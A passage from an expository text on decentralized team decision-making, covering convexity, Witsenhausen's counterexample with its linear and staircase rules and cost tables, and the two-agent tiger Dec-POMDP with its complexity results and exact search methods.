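Costs that vary continuously can also fail to be convex, but a team problem can be convex even if the cost isn't convex in every state. The problem is convex when the expected cost is a convex function of the members' rules, and this depends on what the members can distinguish. In an example by Yüksel and Saldi, the cost is convex in 90 percent of cases and concave in the rest, but the members can't recognize the concave cases. The expected cost of every decision is therefore an average over enough convex cases to make the whole problem convex. If both members could recognize the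 concave cases, the problem would no longer be convex. This better information couldn't make the best achievable result worse, but it would remove the guarantee that improving one rule at a time leads to that result.

The theorem also requires a static team. Witsenhausen's method of converting dynamic teams into static ones does not remove this requirement, because it moves the influence of actions on observations into the cost. Yüksel and Saldi show that the new cost is the old one multiplied by factors that depend on the actions, and this product need not be convex even if the old cost was. The conversion is also sometimes impossible, for example when one member sees exactly which number another has chosen from a continuous range.

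*On the Existence of Optimal Policies for a Class of Static and Sequential Dynamic Teams* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) describes how convexity fails in Witsenhausen's 1968 problem, which, like the power station problem, has a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. The second member's best action is an estimate of what the first member did. Substituting that estimate into the cost makes the expected cost nonconvex in the first member's rule, and the best rules are not linear.

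## Witsenhausen's counterexample: a controller that forgets what it saw

The operators of the two power stations did best by correcting a fixed fraction of each reading. In the 1960s, control theorists sometimes conjectured that linear rules like these are always best when the system is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian. Witsenhausen pointed out that they had proved this only for a single controller with perfect memory. His 1968 problem has just two decisions, but the second decision-maker doesn't know what the first one saw, and linear rules are not the best for it.

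Imagine a technician who has to bring a machine back to position zero. In the morning she measures its position $x_0$ exactly and may shift it by any amount $u_1$, which leaves it at $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. A morning shift costs $k^2u_1^2$. By the afternoon shifting is free, but she has forgotten both $x_0$ and $u_1$, and she has only a gauge that shows $y = x_1 + v$, where $v$ is noise. She shifts the machine back by $u_2$ and pays the square of the distance that remains. Her aim is to minimize

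$$E\big[k^2u_1^2 + (x_1 - u_2)^2\big].$$

The starting position $x_0$ and the noise $v$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variances $\sigma^2$ and 1, respectively. As with forgetful Ana, one person deciding twice is equivalent to two people deciding once each, so control theorists speak of controller 1 and controller 2. Controller 1 has perfect information but is penalized for acting, while controller 2 acts without penalty but gets only a noisy reading. The team is dynamic because controller 1's shift changes what controller 2 reads.

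If controller 2 remembered $x_0$, controller 1 could do nothing, controller 2 could shift the machine back by $x_0$, and the cost would be zero. Any cost under the best rules is therefore due entirely to forgetting.

### The best linear rules

Researchers have studied the case $\sigma = 5$, $k = 0.2$ more than any other. With these values, bringing the machine all the way back in the morning has an average cost of $0.04 \times 25 = 1$. If controller 1 does nothing, controller 2 has to estimate a position with variance 25 from a reading with noise of variance 1, and the expected squared error is $25/26 \approx 0.9615$.

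Other linear rules leave the machine at $x_1 = \lambda x_0$ for some fraction $\lambda$. The expected cost of the morning shift is then $0.04 \times 25(1-\lambda)^2 = (1-\lambda)^2$. Controller 2's best response is also linear, and the error it leaves is $25\lambda^2/(1+25\lambda^2)$, which is the same as $\lambda^2/(\lambda^2+0.04)$. The total is

$$J(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)^2 + \frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2 + 0.04}.$$

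Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, show that the minimum has a simple form whenever $k\sigma = 1$, as it does here. Setting the derivative of $J$ to zero gives

$$(\lambda^2 - \lambda + 0.04)(\lambda^3 + 0.04\lambda - 0.04) = 0.$$

The first factor has roots $\lambda \approx 0.958$ and $\lambda \approx 0.042$. At both roots, $\lambda^2 + 0.04 = \lambda$, so the second term of $J$ equals $\lambda$ and $J$ is $1 - \lambda + \lambda^2 = 1 - 0.04 = 0.96$. The second factor has one root, near 0.303, where $J$ has a local maximum of about 1.18.

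Two linear rules are thus equally good. Controller 1 can leave the machine almost where it was or bring it almost back to zero. Either rule has a cost of 0.96, only 0.16 percent below the cost of leaving everything to controller 2. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) lists the best linear cost as 0.961852, which can't be right, because leaving everything to controller 2 already has a lower cost.

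### Two positions instead of many

Witsenhausen's alternative was to move the machine to $+5$ if $x_0$ is positive and to $-5$ if it is negative. The shift is then the distance from $x_0$ to the nearer of the two positions. The average size of a Gaussian quantity with standard deviation 5 is $5\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 3.99$, so the expected cost of the shift is

$$0.04\,\big(25 - 2\cdot 5\cdot 5\sqrt{2/\pi} + 25\big) = 0.04 \cdot 50\,\big(1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}\big) \approx 0.4042.$$

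Controller 2 can now easily tell where the machine is, because the two possible positions are ten units apart and the gauge is rarely off by more than two or three. A reading of 4.1 almost certainly means $+5$, so controller 2 shifts the machine back by 5, and the gauge's error has no effect. Controller 2 misjudges the side only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations, and this risk adds about 0.00002 to the cost. The total is 0.40425, well under half the cost of the best linear rules.

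This is a case of signalling, because controller 1's shift both moves the machine and is the only message controller 2 receives. A linear rule can narrow the range of possible positions, but every position in that range remains possible, so the gauge's error still affects controller 2's correction until the range is small. The two-position rule instead moves the machine to one of two positions that controller 2 can tell apart. Controller 2 learns almost nothing about $x_0$ beyond its sign, but it only needs to remove the current position $x_1$.

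Two positions near $\pm 4$ work better than $\pm 5$. The typical distance from zero is 3.99, so they require less shifting, and they are still far enough apart to distinguish. Zhu and Başar compute a cost of about 0.3648 for the best pair of positions.

### Staircases

The controllers do better still if controller 1 moves the machine to the nearest of several positions. The shifts are shorter, but neighbouring positions are closer together, so controller 2 confuses them more often. Researchers have searched for the best compromise for decades. The table draws on lists of earlier results compiled by Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, and by Mehmetoglu and colleagues.

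| Year | Number of positions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 2 | 0.4043 |
| 1987 | 2, closer to zero | 0.3650 |
| 1999 | 4 | 0.1926 |
| 2001 | 5, slightly sloped | 0.1701 |
| 2001 | 7, slightly sloped | 0.16731 |
| 2009 | 7, slightly sloped | 0.16708 |
| 2011 | 8, slightly sloped | 0.166925 |
| 2014 | 10, slightly sloped | 0.166923 |

In *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, Tseng (2020) credits a 2017 algorithm with the lowest cost found by then and describes a version that runs thirty times faster.

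A plot of the position $x_1$ against $x_0$ looks like a staircase. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2020) lists the seven positions in the second rule of 2001 as 0, $\pm 6.5$, $\pm 13.2$ and $\pm 19.9$. Neighbouring positions are about 6.6 apart, so a reading falls closer to the wrong one only when the noise exceeds about 3.3 standard deviations, which happens roughly once in a thousand times. About 0.132 of the total cost of 0.167 comes from the morning's shifts, and 0.035 comes from the afternoon's errors.

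The steps slope slightly upward. Suppose $x_0$ belongs to a step near position $m$, and controller 2 will shift the machine back by almost exactly $m$. Controller 1's best choice then minimizes $k^2(x_1 - x_0)^2 + (x_1 - m)^2$, which gives $x_1 = (k^2x_0 + m)/(1+k^2)$. It stops slightly short of $m$ to save effort, so each step has a slope of about $k^2/(1+k^2)$, or about 0.04 for $k = 0.2$.

The formula also fits a pattern that earlier researchers had noticed. Near-optimal staircases have almost flat steps when shifting carries a small penalty, and steps with a slope close to one when the penalty is large. In *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025) argue that saving effort matters most when the penalty is large, so controller 1 just moves the machine towards zero by one of a few fixed amounts.

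Additional steps make less and less difference to the cost. Kron and colleagues found staircases with six, seven and eight positions whose costs differ by less than 0.00003. Mehmetoglu and colleagues lowered the cost by only 0.0000003 when they went from eight positions to ten. The additional steps lie far from zero, where $x_0$ almost never falls.

### Why the problem is hard

Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists for every $k$ and $\sigma$, but he could not find it, partly because the best linear pair passes the person-by-person test. If controller 2 follows a linear rule, controller 1's cost is quadratic in $x_1$, so the best reply is linear. If controller 1 follows a linear rule, $x_1$ and $y$ are jointly Gaussian, so the best reply is again linear. Neither controller can lower this pair's cost of 0.96 by changing only their own rule, although together they could lower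 it to 0.167. Radner's theorem rules this out in a static team with the same kind of cost.

The cost is not convex even among the linear rules. The fractions 0.958 and 0.042 both give a cost of 0.96, but their average, $\lambda = 0.5$, gives about 1.11. One of the two better rules barely moves the machine, which keeps the morning's cost low, and the other brings it almost all the way back, which makes its position easy to estimate. Bringing it halfway back adds a good deal to the morning's cost and still leaves the position hard to estimate.

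To describe the general difficulty, Witsenhausen assumed that controller 2 always replies in the best way and wrote the cost as

$$k^2E[u_1^2] + 1 - I(y).$$

Here $I(y)$ is the Fisher information of the gauge reading, which measures how steeply the reading's probability density rises and falls. Controller 1 must shift the machine as little as possible while giving the reading a density with sharp peaks. Witsenhausen's computer experiments suggested that this nonconvex cost has very many, perhaps infinitely many, stationary points.

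The solution a numerical method finds therefore depends on where it starts. Kron and colleagues improved one controller's rule at a time. They began with $k = 3$, where controller 1 hardly acts, and lowered $k$ in stages to 0.2, starting each stage from the previous solution. Mehmetoglu and colleagues first let controller 1 choose at random among several linear pieces. As they gradually removed the randomness, new steps appeared. Both methods avoid many poor solutions, but neither guarantees that its final staircase is the best.

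In the 1980s Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem, in which the random quantities take finitely many values, is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for every instance is therefore as unlikely as one for the general static team problem. The result covers the discrete problem with arbitrary probabilities, so it does not prove that the Gaussian case is hard.

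Linear rules can be optimal even when one controller can signal to the other. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, recall that Bansal and Başar proved this in 1987 for a family of two-stage problems with this information structure, where linear rules are optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two controllers' decisions. In Witsenhausen's problem, the afternoon cost $(x_1-u_2)^2$ contains the product $-2x_1u_2$.

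Suppose instead that controller 2 had to guess the original position, at a cost of $(x_0-u_2)^2$, with everything else unchanged. Controller 1's shift would still be the only way to send a message, but the product would disappear from the cost, and linear rules would be optimal for every $k$ and $\sigma$. Neither controller can change the original position, whereas in Witsenhausen's version controller 1 can change the quantity that controller 2 has to guess and so make it easier to guess.

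### How much linear rules can lose

At the standard values, the cost of the best linear rules is nearly six times that of the best staircase. Mitter and Sahai proved in 1999 that this ratio has no upper limit. The ratio grows as $k$ shrinks with $k\sigma$ held at 1. The best linear cost is then $1-k^2$, which approaches 1. If Controller 1 instead rounds $x_0$ to the nearest point of an evenly spaced grid, the cost of the shifts depends on the grid's spacing and hardly at all on $\sigma$.

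When $k = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 100$, the best linear cost is 0.9999. With grid points 9.92 apart, the average squared shift is about $9.92^2/12 \approx 8.2$, so the shifts add about 0.0008 to the cost. Misreadings add less than 0.0001. The grid's total cost is therefore less than a thousandth of the best linear cost. As $k$ falls further, controller 1 can widen the grid slowly, so that both parts of the cost approach zero.

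By contrast, the best of a set of simple nonlinear rules, such as rounding to a grid, always comes within a fixed factor of the optimum. Grover, Park and Sahai proved this by comparing such rules with a lower bound on what any rule can achieve, and the same factor holds for all $k$ and $\sigma$. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) treats a version in which the position is a list of $m$ numbers, with the original problem as the case $m = 1$. The grid becomes a lattice, and in two dimensions a hexagonal lattice does better than a square one. With this guarantee, an engineer can choose a reasonable rule without solving the problem exactly, but the guarantee can't be used to tell whether a given staircase is optimal.

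### The exact boundary of linear rules

Witsenhausen had shown that linear rules lose for some values of $k$ and $\sigma$, and it was unclear for decades exactly which. In October 2026 Lu and Li proved that the answer depends on a threshold $k_c(\sigma)$. If $k \ge k_c(\sigma)$, the best rules are linear, and they are unique apart from changes on events of probability zero. If $k < k_c(\sigma)$, every optimal rule for controller 1 is nonlinear. The threshold is zero for $\sigma \le \tfrac12$, so linear rules are always best there. For larger $\sigma$ it is

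$$k_c(\sigma) = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2},$$

where $q$ is the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

$$\sigma^2\,q\,(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1.$$

| $\sigma$ | $q$ | Threshold $k_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | – | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.731 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.337 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 1.98 |
| very large | near 0 | near 2 |

Linear rules are thus optimal whenever shifting is penalized heavily enough ($k \ge 2$ always suffices) or the machine starts close enough to zero. At $\sigma = 5$, the threshold is about ten times the standard value of $k$, so the standard case is well inside the region where nonlinear rules do better.

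The proof turns on what controller 1 does with extremely large values of $x_0$. Suppose that under an optimal rule the ratio $x_1/x_0$ settles down to some number $\alpha$ as $x_0$ grows. Lu and Li show that $\alpha$ must satisfy

$$k^2(1-\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{(1+\alpha^2\sigma^2)^2},$$

which is also the condition for the best linear rule. They then change the rules only for $x_0$ above some huge number $T$. Controller 1 moves the machine to the single position $cT$ in all these cases, and controller 2 treats any reading near $cT$ as meaning exactly $cT$. The change pays if $c$ meets two conditions:

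- The new shifts must cost less than the old rules did for the same $x_0$, which requires $(c-1)^2 < 1-\alpha$.
- Readings near $cT$ must hardly ever come from smaller values of $x_0$, which requires $c^2 > \alpha^2 + 1/\sigma^2$.

If some $c$ above 1 meets both conditions, the original rule was not optimal, so the ratio cannot settle. At the standard values, $c = 1.1$ works for every $\alpha$ that satisfies the equation. If no such $c$ exists, Lu and Li compare every possible distribution of $x_1$ with a Gaussian one to prove that the linear rules beat all others. The two arguments meet exactly at the threshold, so together they cover every case.

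Just below the threshold, the advantage of nonlinear rules may be too small to notice. The improvement in the proof occurs only when $x_0$ exceeds $T$, and $T$ may be many standard deviations from zero. Lu and Li also searched numerically for better rules at 192 combinations of $k$ and $\sigma$. They found none at the 86 combinations above the threshold, as the theorem requires, and found improvements at only 39 of the 106 below it. They note that such a search can miss gains confined to rare values of $x_0$. When Kron and colleagues lowered $k$ in stages at $\sigma = 5$, visible steps appeared only when $k$ was between 0.6 and 0.4, well below the threshold of 1.98.

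### Why nobody found a formula

Lu and Li also proved that, below the threshold, no optimal rule for controller 1 is tame. In mathematical logic, a function is tame, roughly, if it belongs to a family of functions in which every condition on a single number holds on only finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials, exponentials and staircases with finitely many steps are tame. The sine function on the whole line is not, because it crosses zero infinitely often. A tame function that stays within fixed limits must eventually stop oscillating and approach a single value as its input grows.

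Under an optimal rule below the threshold, the ratio $x_1/x_0$ keeps moving between a lower and a higher value as $x_0$ grows, and the gap between them does not shrink to zero. The staircases found numerically each have finitely many pieces, so none of them can be exactly optimal. An infinite staircase with equal steps is not tame, but it cannot be optimal either, because its ratio $x_1/x_0$ tends to 1, whereas an optimal rule's departures from any straight line through zero must grow in proportion to $x_0$.

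Lu and Li's result concerns exact optimality and does not imply that staircases or other tame rules must have a noticeably higher cost in practice. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) already contained a proof that rules with finitely many steps can come as close to the optimal cost as one likes, provided the steps are fine enough and cover a wide enough range.

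Lu and Li settled when linear rules are optimal, gave the optimal rules in that region, and explained why the search for an ordinary formula in the other region had failed, so older descriptions of the counterexample as simply unsolved are out of date. The exact optimal cost at $\sigma = 5$, $k = 0.2$ is still unknown, as is the gap between it and the cost of the best staircase found so far. Lu and Li conjecture that a matching lower bound will be hard to find because the optimal rules are complex, and they expect numerical approximation to remain the most practical approach.

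The theorem also shows that Telsang and colleagues were wrong to treat $k = 1$ as a case in which linear rules are optimal for $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 5$. Both cases lie below the threshold, so the optimal rules are nonlinear. The mistake was easy to make for $\sigma = 1$, where their computation gave the same cost as the best linear rules to six decimal places.

Zhao and colleagues erred in the other direction. They concluded from simulations with $\sigma^2 = 10$ that linear rules are suboptimal for every positive $k$, and offered this as a partial answer to a question that was still open in 2025. But at that variance, linear rules are optimal when $k$ is above a threshold of about 1.95.

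### More than two stages

In November 2026 Zhu and Başar extended the problem to any number of controllers, so it can also model a person who forgets more than once in a day. Each controller after the first gets only a noisy reading of where the previous one left the machine, and every controller except the last is penalized for shifting it. A controller in the middle has to interpret the previous controller's signal and send its own with the same shift. If the controllers passed on everything they knew, the total penalty would again be zero.

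Zhu and Başar solved the version in which every controller except the last must use a linear rule. The machine's position then stays Gaussian at every stage. Its variance summarizes everything the earlier controllers did, so one can find the best rules by working backwards, which is impossible for the unrestricted problem.

With three controllers, $k = 0.2$, a starting variance of 25 and noise of variance 1 in each reading, they found three local minima:

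| Strategy | What the first two controllers do | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | The first removes about half of $x_0$, the second shifts back by three quarters of its reading | 0.901 |
| Cancel | The first removes about 95 percent of $x_0$, the second does very little | 0.958 |
| Defer | Both do very little and leave the work to the third | 0.958 |

Of the three strategies, cancelling is best when the starting variance is below about 21.9, relay is best between there and about 28.2, and deferring is best above that. The best linear rules change abruptly at both thresholds, so a small error in estimating the variance could lead a designer to a completely different strategy. Zhu and Başar also prove that, for any number of stages, the advantage of linear signalling over leaving everything to the last controller vanishes as the starting variance grows.

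Nonlinear rules do much better here too. If controller 1 uses the best two-stage staircase and controller 2 does nothing, controller 3 faces the same task as controller 2 in the original problem, and the total cost is again about 0.167. Controller 2 could presumably lower the cost further by reading the staircase and returning drifted positions to their steps, but Zhu and Başar leave open which nonlinear rules are best for longer chains.

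## Two agents and a hidden tiger: decentralized control over time

Witsenhausen's two controllers act once each, but many teams act repeatedly while their situation changes. For example, a team of robots might empty the bins in an office, with each robot able to see only the bins nearby. Computer scientists describe such a team with a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) introduced a small, widely used example by adding a second agent to an older puzzle about a tiger.

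Two agents stand in a corridor with two closed doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a treasure. At each step, each agent either listens or opens a door. The agents can't see or talk to each other, but they agree on a plan before they enter, and they share whatever reward or penalty follows.

### The parts of the model

Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, define a Dec-POMDP by nine components:

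| Component | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|
| Agents | Two |
| States | Tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| Starting probabilities | One half each |
| Actions of each agent | Listen, open left, open right |
| Transition function: the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | The tiger stays put while both agents listen. If anyone opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door. |
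| Observations of each agent | A sound from the left, a sound from the right |
| Observation function: the probability of each observation, given the actions and the new state | If both agents listened, each hears the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Otherwise the sounds are random. |
| Reward function | See the next table |
| Horizon: the number of steps | Two, three or more |

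"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions, and not on anything earlier. The rewards favour acting together:

| What the agents do | Team's reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure's door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

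The agents don't see these rewards, because in this model they learn only from their observations, and a reward of −101 would reveal where the tiger had been. An agent who listens while the other opens a door hears a random sound and can't tell that the tiger may have moved.

A decision rule specifies an agent's action after every sequence of sounds it might have heard. The rule doesn't need to include the agent's past actions, because the agent can work them out from the rule and the sounds. As in the shipyard, the agents can't do better by randomizing independently than by following the best deterministic rules.

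### Two steps and three steps

Suppose the agents have two steps and both listen first. Both hear the correct side with probability $0.85^2 = 0.7225$, both hear the wrong side with probability 0.0225, and they hear different sides with probability 0.255. If each agent then opens the door opposite the sound, the expected reward of the second step is

$$0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50 - 0.255 \times 100 = -12.175.$$

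The agents open different doors about a quarter of the time, and they lose more from this than they gain the rest of the time. If only one opens a door, the expected reward is $0.85 \times 9 - 0.15 \times 101 = -7.5$. Listening again gives −2, so the best separate plan is to listen twice, for a total of −4.

Agents who could compare their sounds after the first step would open a door if the sounds agreed and listen again if they didn't. Their expected total would be

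$$-2 + 0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50 - 0.255 \times 2 = 10.815.$$

Sharing one sound each is therefore worth nearly 15 to this team.

With three steps, separate agents can do better than listening throughout. Each listens twice, then opens the door opposite the sounds if both came from the same side, and otherwise listens again. An agent who follows this rule opens the treasure's door with probability 0.7225, opens the tiger's door with probability 0.0225, and listens with probability 0.255. The third step then turns out as follows:

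| Third step | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | 0.5220 | 20 | 10.440 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | 0.3685 | 9 | 3.316 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.130 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.251 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.159 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.025 |

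The contributions add up to 9.19, and subtracting 4 for the first two steps leaves 5.19. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, found by exact search that no pair of rules does better. Nair and colleagues had reported an optimum of −6, which is what the agents get by listening three times, but this is too low because the plan above gets 5.19 with their own tables.

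Agents who pooled their sounds after every step would expect a total reward of about 13.0 over three steps, so sharing now adds about 7.8. It adds less than in the two-step problem because each agent can partly make up for not knowing what the other heard by listening a second time.

Adding a fourth step lowers the best total the agents can reach separately to 4.80. To reach it, each agent listens three times and opens a door only if all three sounds agree. The third sound raises the expected reward of the last step from 9.19 to 10.80, but listening for it subtracts 2 from the total, and the agents can't leave the corridor early.

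### Why a belief about the tiger is not enough

A single agent in the corridor could keep track of the probability that the tiger is on the left. The probability would start at 0.5, rise to 0.85 after one sound from the left and to 0.97 after two, and return to 0.5 after one sound from each side. This probability, called a belief, summarizes everything in the agent's history that matters for the future, so dynamic programming only has to find the best action for each belief instead of for each history.

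This fails when there is a second agent. Suppose that only one step is left and agent 1, having heard one sound from the left, believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. If agent 2 is going to listen, agent 1 should listen too, for a reward of −2. But suppose agent 2 is going to open the left door whatever it has heard. Agent 1's expected rewards are then:

- **Listen:** $0.85 \times (-101) + 0.15 \times 9 = -84.5$
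- **Open right:** −100, because the agents open different doors
- **Open left:** $0.85 \times (-50) + 0.15 \times 20 = -39.5$

Agent 1 should now open the door that probably hides the tiger. Its best action differs between the two cases even though its belief about the tiger is the same.

Agent 1 therefore needs a probability for each combination of the tiger's location and the sounds agent 2 has heard, since those sounds determine what agent 2 will do. Nair and colleagues define such a belief. But it can be calculated only once agent 2's rule is fixed, so a planner has to find both rules together, as with forgetful Ana's two rules. Each agent remembers the sounds it has heard but acts without knowing what the other heard earlier, so the information structure is nonclassical. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) gives this as the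 reason standard dynamic programming does not apply.

A planner who can't compress histories into beliefs has to choose an action for every history. Before its last action in an $h$-step problem, an agent has heard $h-1$ sounds, each from the left or the right. Over the whole problem, it can face $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{h-1} = 2^h - 1$ histories. It has three actions to choose from in each, so there are $3^{2^h-1}$ possible rules.

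| Steps | Situations per agent | Rules per agent | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | 14 million | $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 6 | 63 | $1.1 \times 10^{30}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{60}$ |

Each additional step squares the number of pairs and multiplies the result by nine. This growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The number grows even faster with more actions and observations. In a problem where two robots push boxes, with four actions and five observations each, Oliehoek and Amato count about $7 \times 10^{187}$ pairs of rules for four steps. The number of states does not affect these counts, but it does affect how long each pair takes to evaluate.

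### How hard the general problem is

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no efficient alternative to checking all these rules works on every problem. They studied whether a given Dec-POMDP with fewer steps than states has a set of rules whose expected total reward is at least $K$. For two or more agents, this yes-or-no question is NEXP-complete.

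NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which one could check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution may itself be exponentially long, like a table that lists an action for every history. A question is complete for NEXP if it is in the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it.

Mathematicians have proved that some questions in NEXP have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the Dec-POMDP question has none either. The hardness results for static teams and for the discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem are weaker, because they rule out such an algorithm only if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. Solving a Dec-POMDP probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, although that rests on an unproved assumption.

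| Who decides | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent who sees the state | P-complete | A polynomial-time algorithm exists |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory is enough. Known exact algorithms take exponential time, and a polynomial-time one is unlikely but not ruled out |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time algorithm exists |

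The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square board. Certain pairs of tiles may not lie next to each other, and the task is to decide whether the whole board can still be covered. Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a problem for two agents. Each agent learns the position of one randomly chosen square, a binary digit at a time, and then names a tile for it. The team loses 1 if the answers conflict, such as when the agents name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares.

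Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so each needs an answer for every square, and their answers must fit together for every pair of squares. The agents can be sure to avoid a loss only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole board. On a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, forty steps are enough to reveal both positions, but a tiling has over a million tiles. A single agent who saw both squares would only have to name two tiles that fit each other.

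The difficulty comes mainly from dividing the observations among the agents, rather than from the hidden state. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem remains NEXP-complete for three agents even if their combined observations always reveal the state exactly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. A channel that made all observations public would restore a common belief and turn the problem back into a centralized one.

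More limited communication may not make a problem easier to solve in the worst case. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) studied several classes of problem, some solvable in polynomial time and others NEXP-complete. Allowing direct or indirect communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class, although it could improve the agents' results.

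Restricting how the agents affect each other makes a larger difference. Suppose the state has a separate part for each agent, which that agent sees exactly. If no agent's actions influence another's part or observations, and the agents' rewards add up, the problem splits into one easy problem per agent. If the rewards instead depend on what the agents do together, the problem is NP-complete. According to Oliehoek and Amato, it becomes NEXP-complete again if an agent's actions can influence either another's part or another's observations.

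### Approximate answers and endless problems

Rabinovich and colleagues proved in 2003 that finding nearly optimal rules, whose expected reward is within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the best, is also NEXP-complete. As Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2013) point out in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, this limits the fast methods that people use on large problems. No such method can guarantee how close its answer is to the optimum on every problem, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are equal. Researchers therefore need exact solutions of small problems to judge how good the fast methods are.

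If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. This holds even for a single agent with partial observations, so it holds for teams too.

Discounting makes an approximate answer possible again. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step's rewards count for 0.9 times as much as those of the step before, so rewards far in the future hardly matter. A planner can then stop once all the remaining rewards together are worth less than $\varepsilon$. But for the tiger problem with $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard bound requires a plan of 66 steps, and even a six-step plan allows $10^{60}$ pairs of rules.

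### Exact search on small problems

Despite the worst-case results, a method can still solve many particular problems quickly. Nair and colleagues improved one agent's rule at a time while holding the other's fixed. For three steps, this took about 7,000 evaluations, compared with more than four million for a search through every pair of rules. Fixing one agent's rule leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, so they could also use dynamic programming for each improvement. That version handled seven steps in about thirty seconds.

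As in the steel example, the method can stop before it finds the best pair. Nair and colleagues tried a variant in which the agents are not penalized for opening the right-hand door together when the tiger is behind it. Opening that door together without listening then earns 10 per step on average, or 20 over two steps. The search sometimes ended with both agents listening twice, which earns −4, because an agent who opened a door alone would lower the score further. Restarting from other random rules found the better plan.

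Multiagent A\*, an exact method from 2005, builds plans forward from the first step. For each unfinished plan, it adds the expected reward so far to an optimistic estimate of the rest, and it discards the plan if the total is below what some finished plan already earns. A tighter estimate lets the search discard more plans. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis compared three estimates on the four-step tiger problem:

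| The estimate assumes that from now on | Search time |
|---|---|
| The agents see where the tiger is | 5 days |
| The agents share their sounds at once | 99 minutes |
| The agents share their sounds one step late | 53 minutes |

The three-step problem took 0.02 seconds with either of the tighter estimates.

Later methods exploit regularities in the problem. Oliehoek and colleagues merged histories that are equivalent for planning. For example, if both agents have only listened so far, an agent learns exactly as much from hearing left and then right as from hearing right and then left. Merging such histories let the researchers solve many problems over far longer horizons than one would expect from doubly exponential growth, and obtain the first exact results for general problems with more than three agents.

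Adding agents multiplies the possibilities at every step. In the $n$-agent tiger problem of *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024), the agents have $3^n$ combinations of actions, or 59,049 for ten agents. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) reduces this growth for interchangeable agents by counting how many follow each rule, without recording which ones. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) instead considers only problems in which actions have predictable effects, and adapts the method of improving one agent at a time to large problems of this kind.

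### Agents with a few memory states

If a problem never ends, a rule that depends on the whole history would need unlimited memory. The usual alternative is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states. Each state prescribes an action, and each observation moves the controller to another state. The agent remembers nothing of its history except its current state.

With a discount factor of 0.9, two tiger agents who listen forever get −20. According to Oliehoek and Amato, the best deterministic controllers with three memory states each raise this to about −14.12. One agent listens until it hears the tiger on the left twice in a row, then opens the right door and starts again. The other does the same with the sides reversed. As in the shipyard, members in identical positions do best with different rules. Together the agents listen for the tiger on both sides, but one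 may open a door and so move the tiger while the other is still counting sounds.

With six memory states each, the agents can do much better by repeating the three-step plan forever: listen, listen, open a door if the sounds agreed, then start again regardless of what happened. The agents stay synchronized, so both know when the tiger may have moved. Each round is worth $-2 - 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 9.19 = 3.64$ and counts $0.9^3 = 0.729$ times as much as the round before it. The total is $3.64/(1-0.729) \approx 13.4$.

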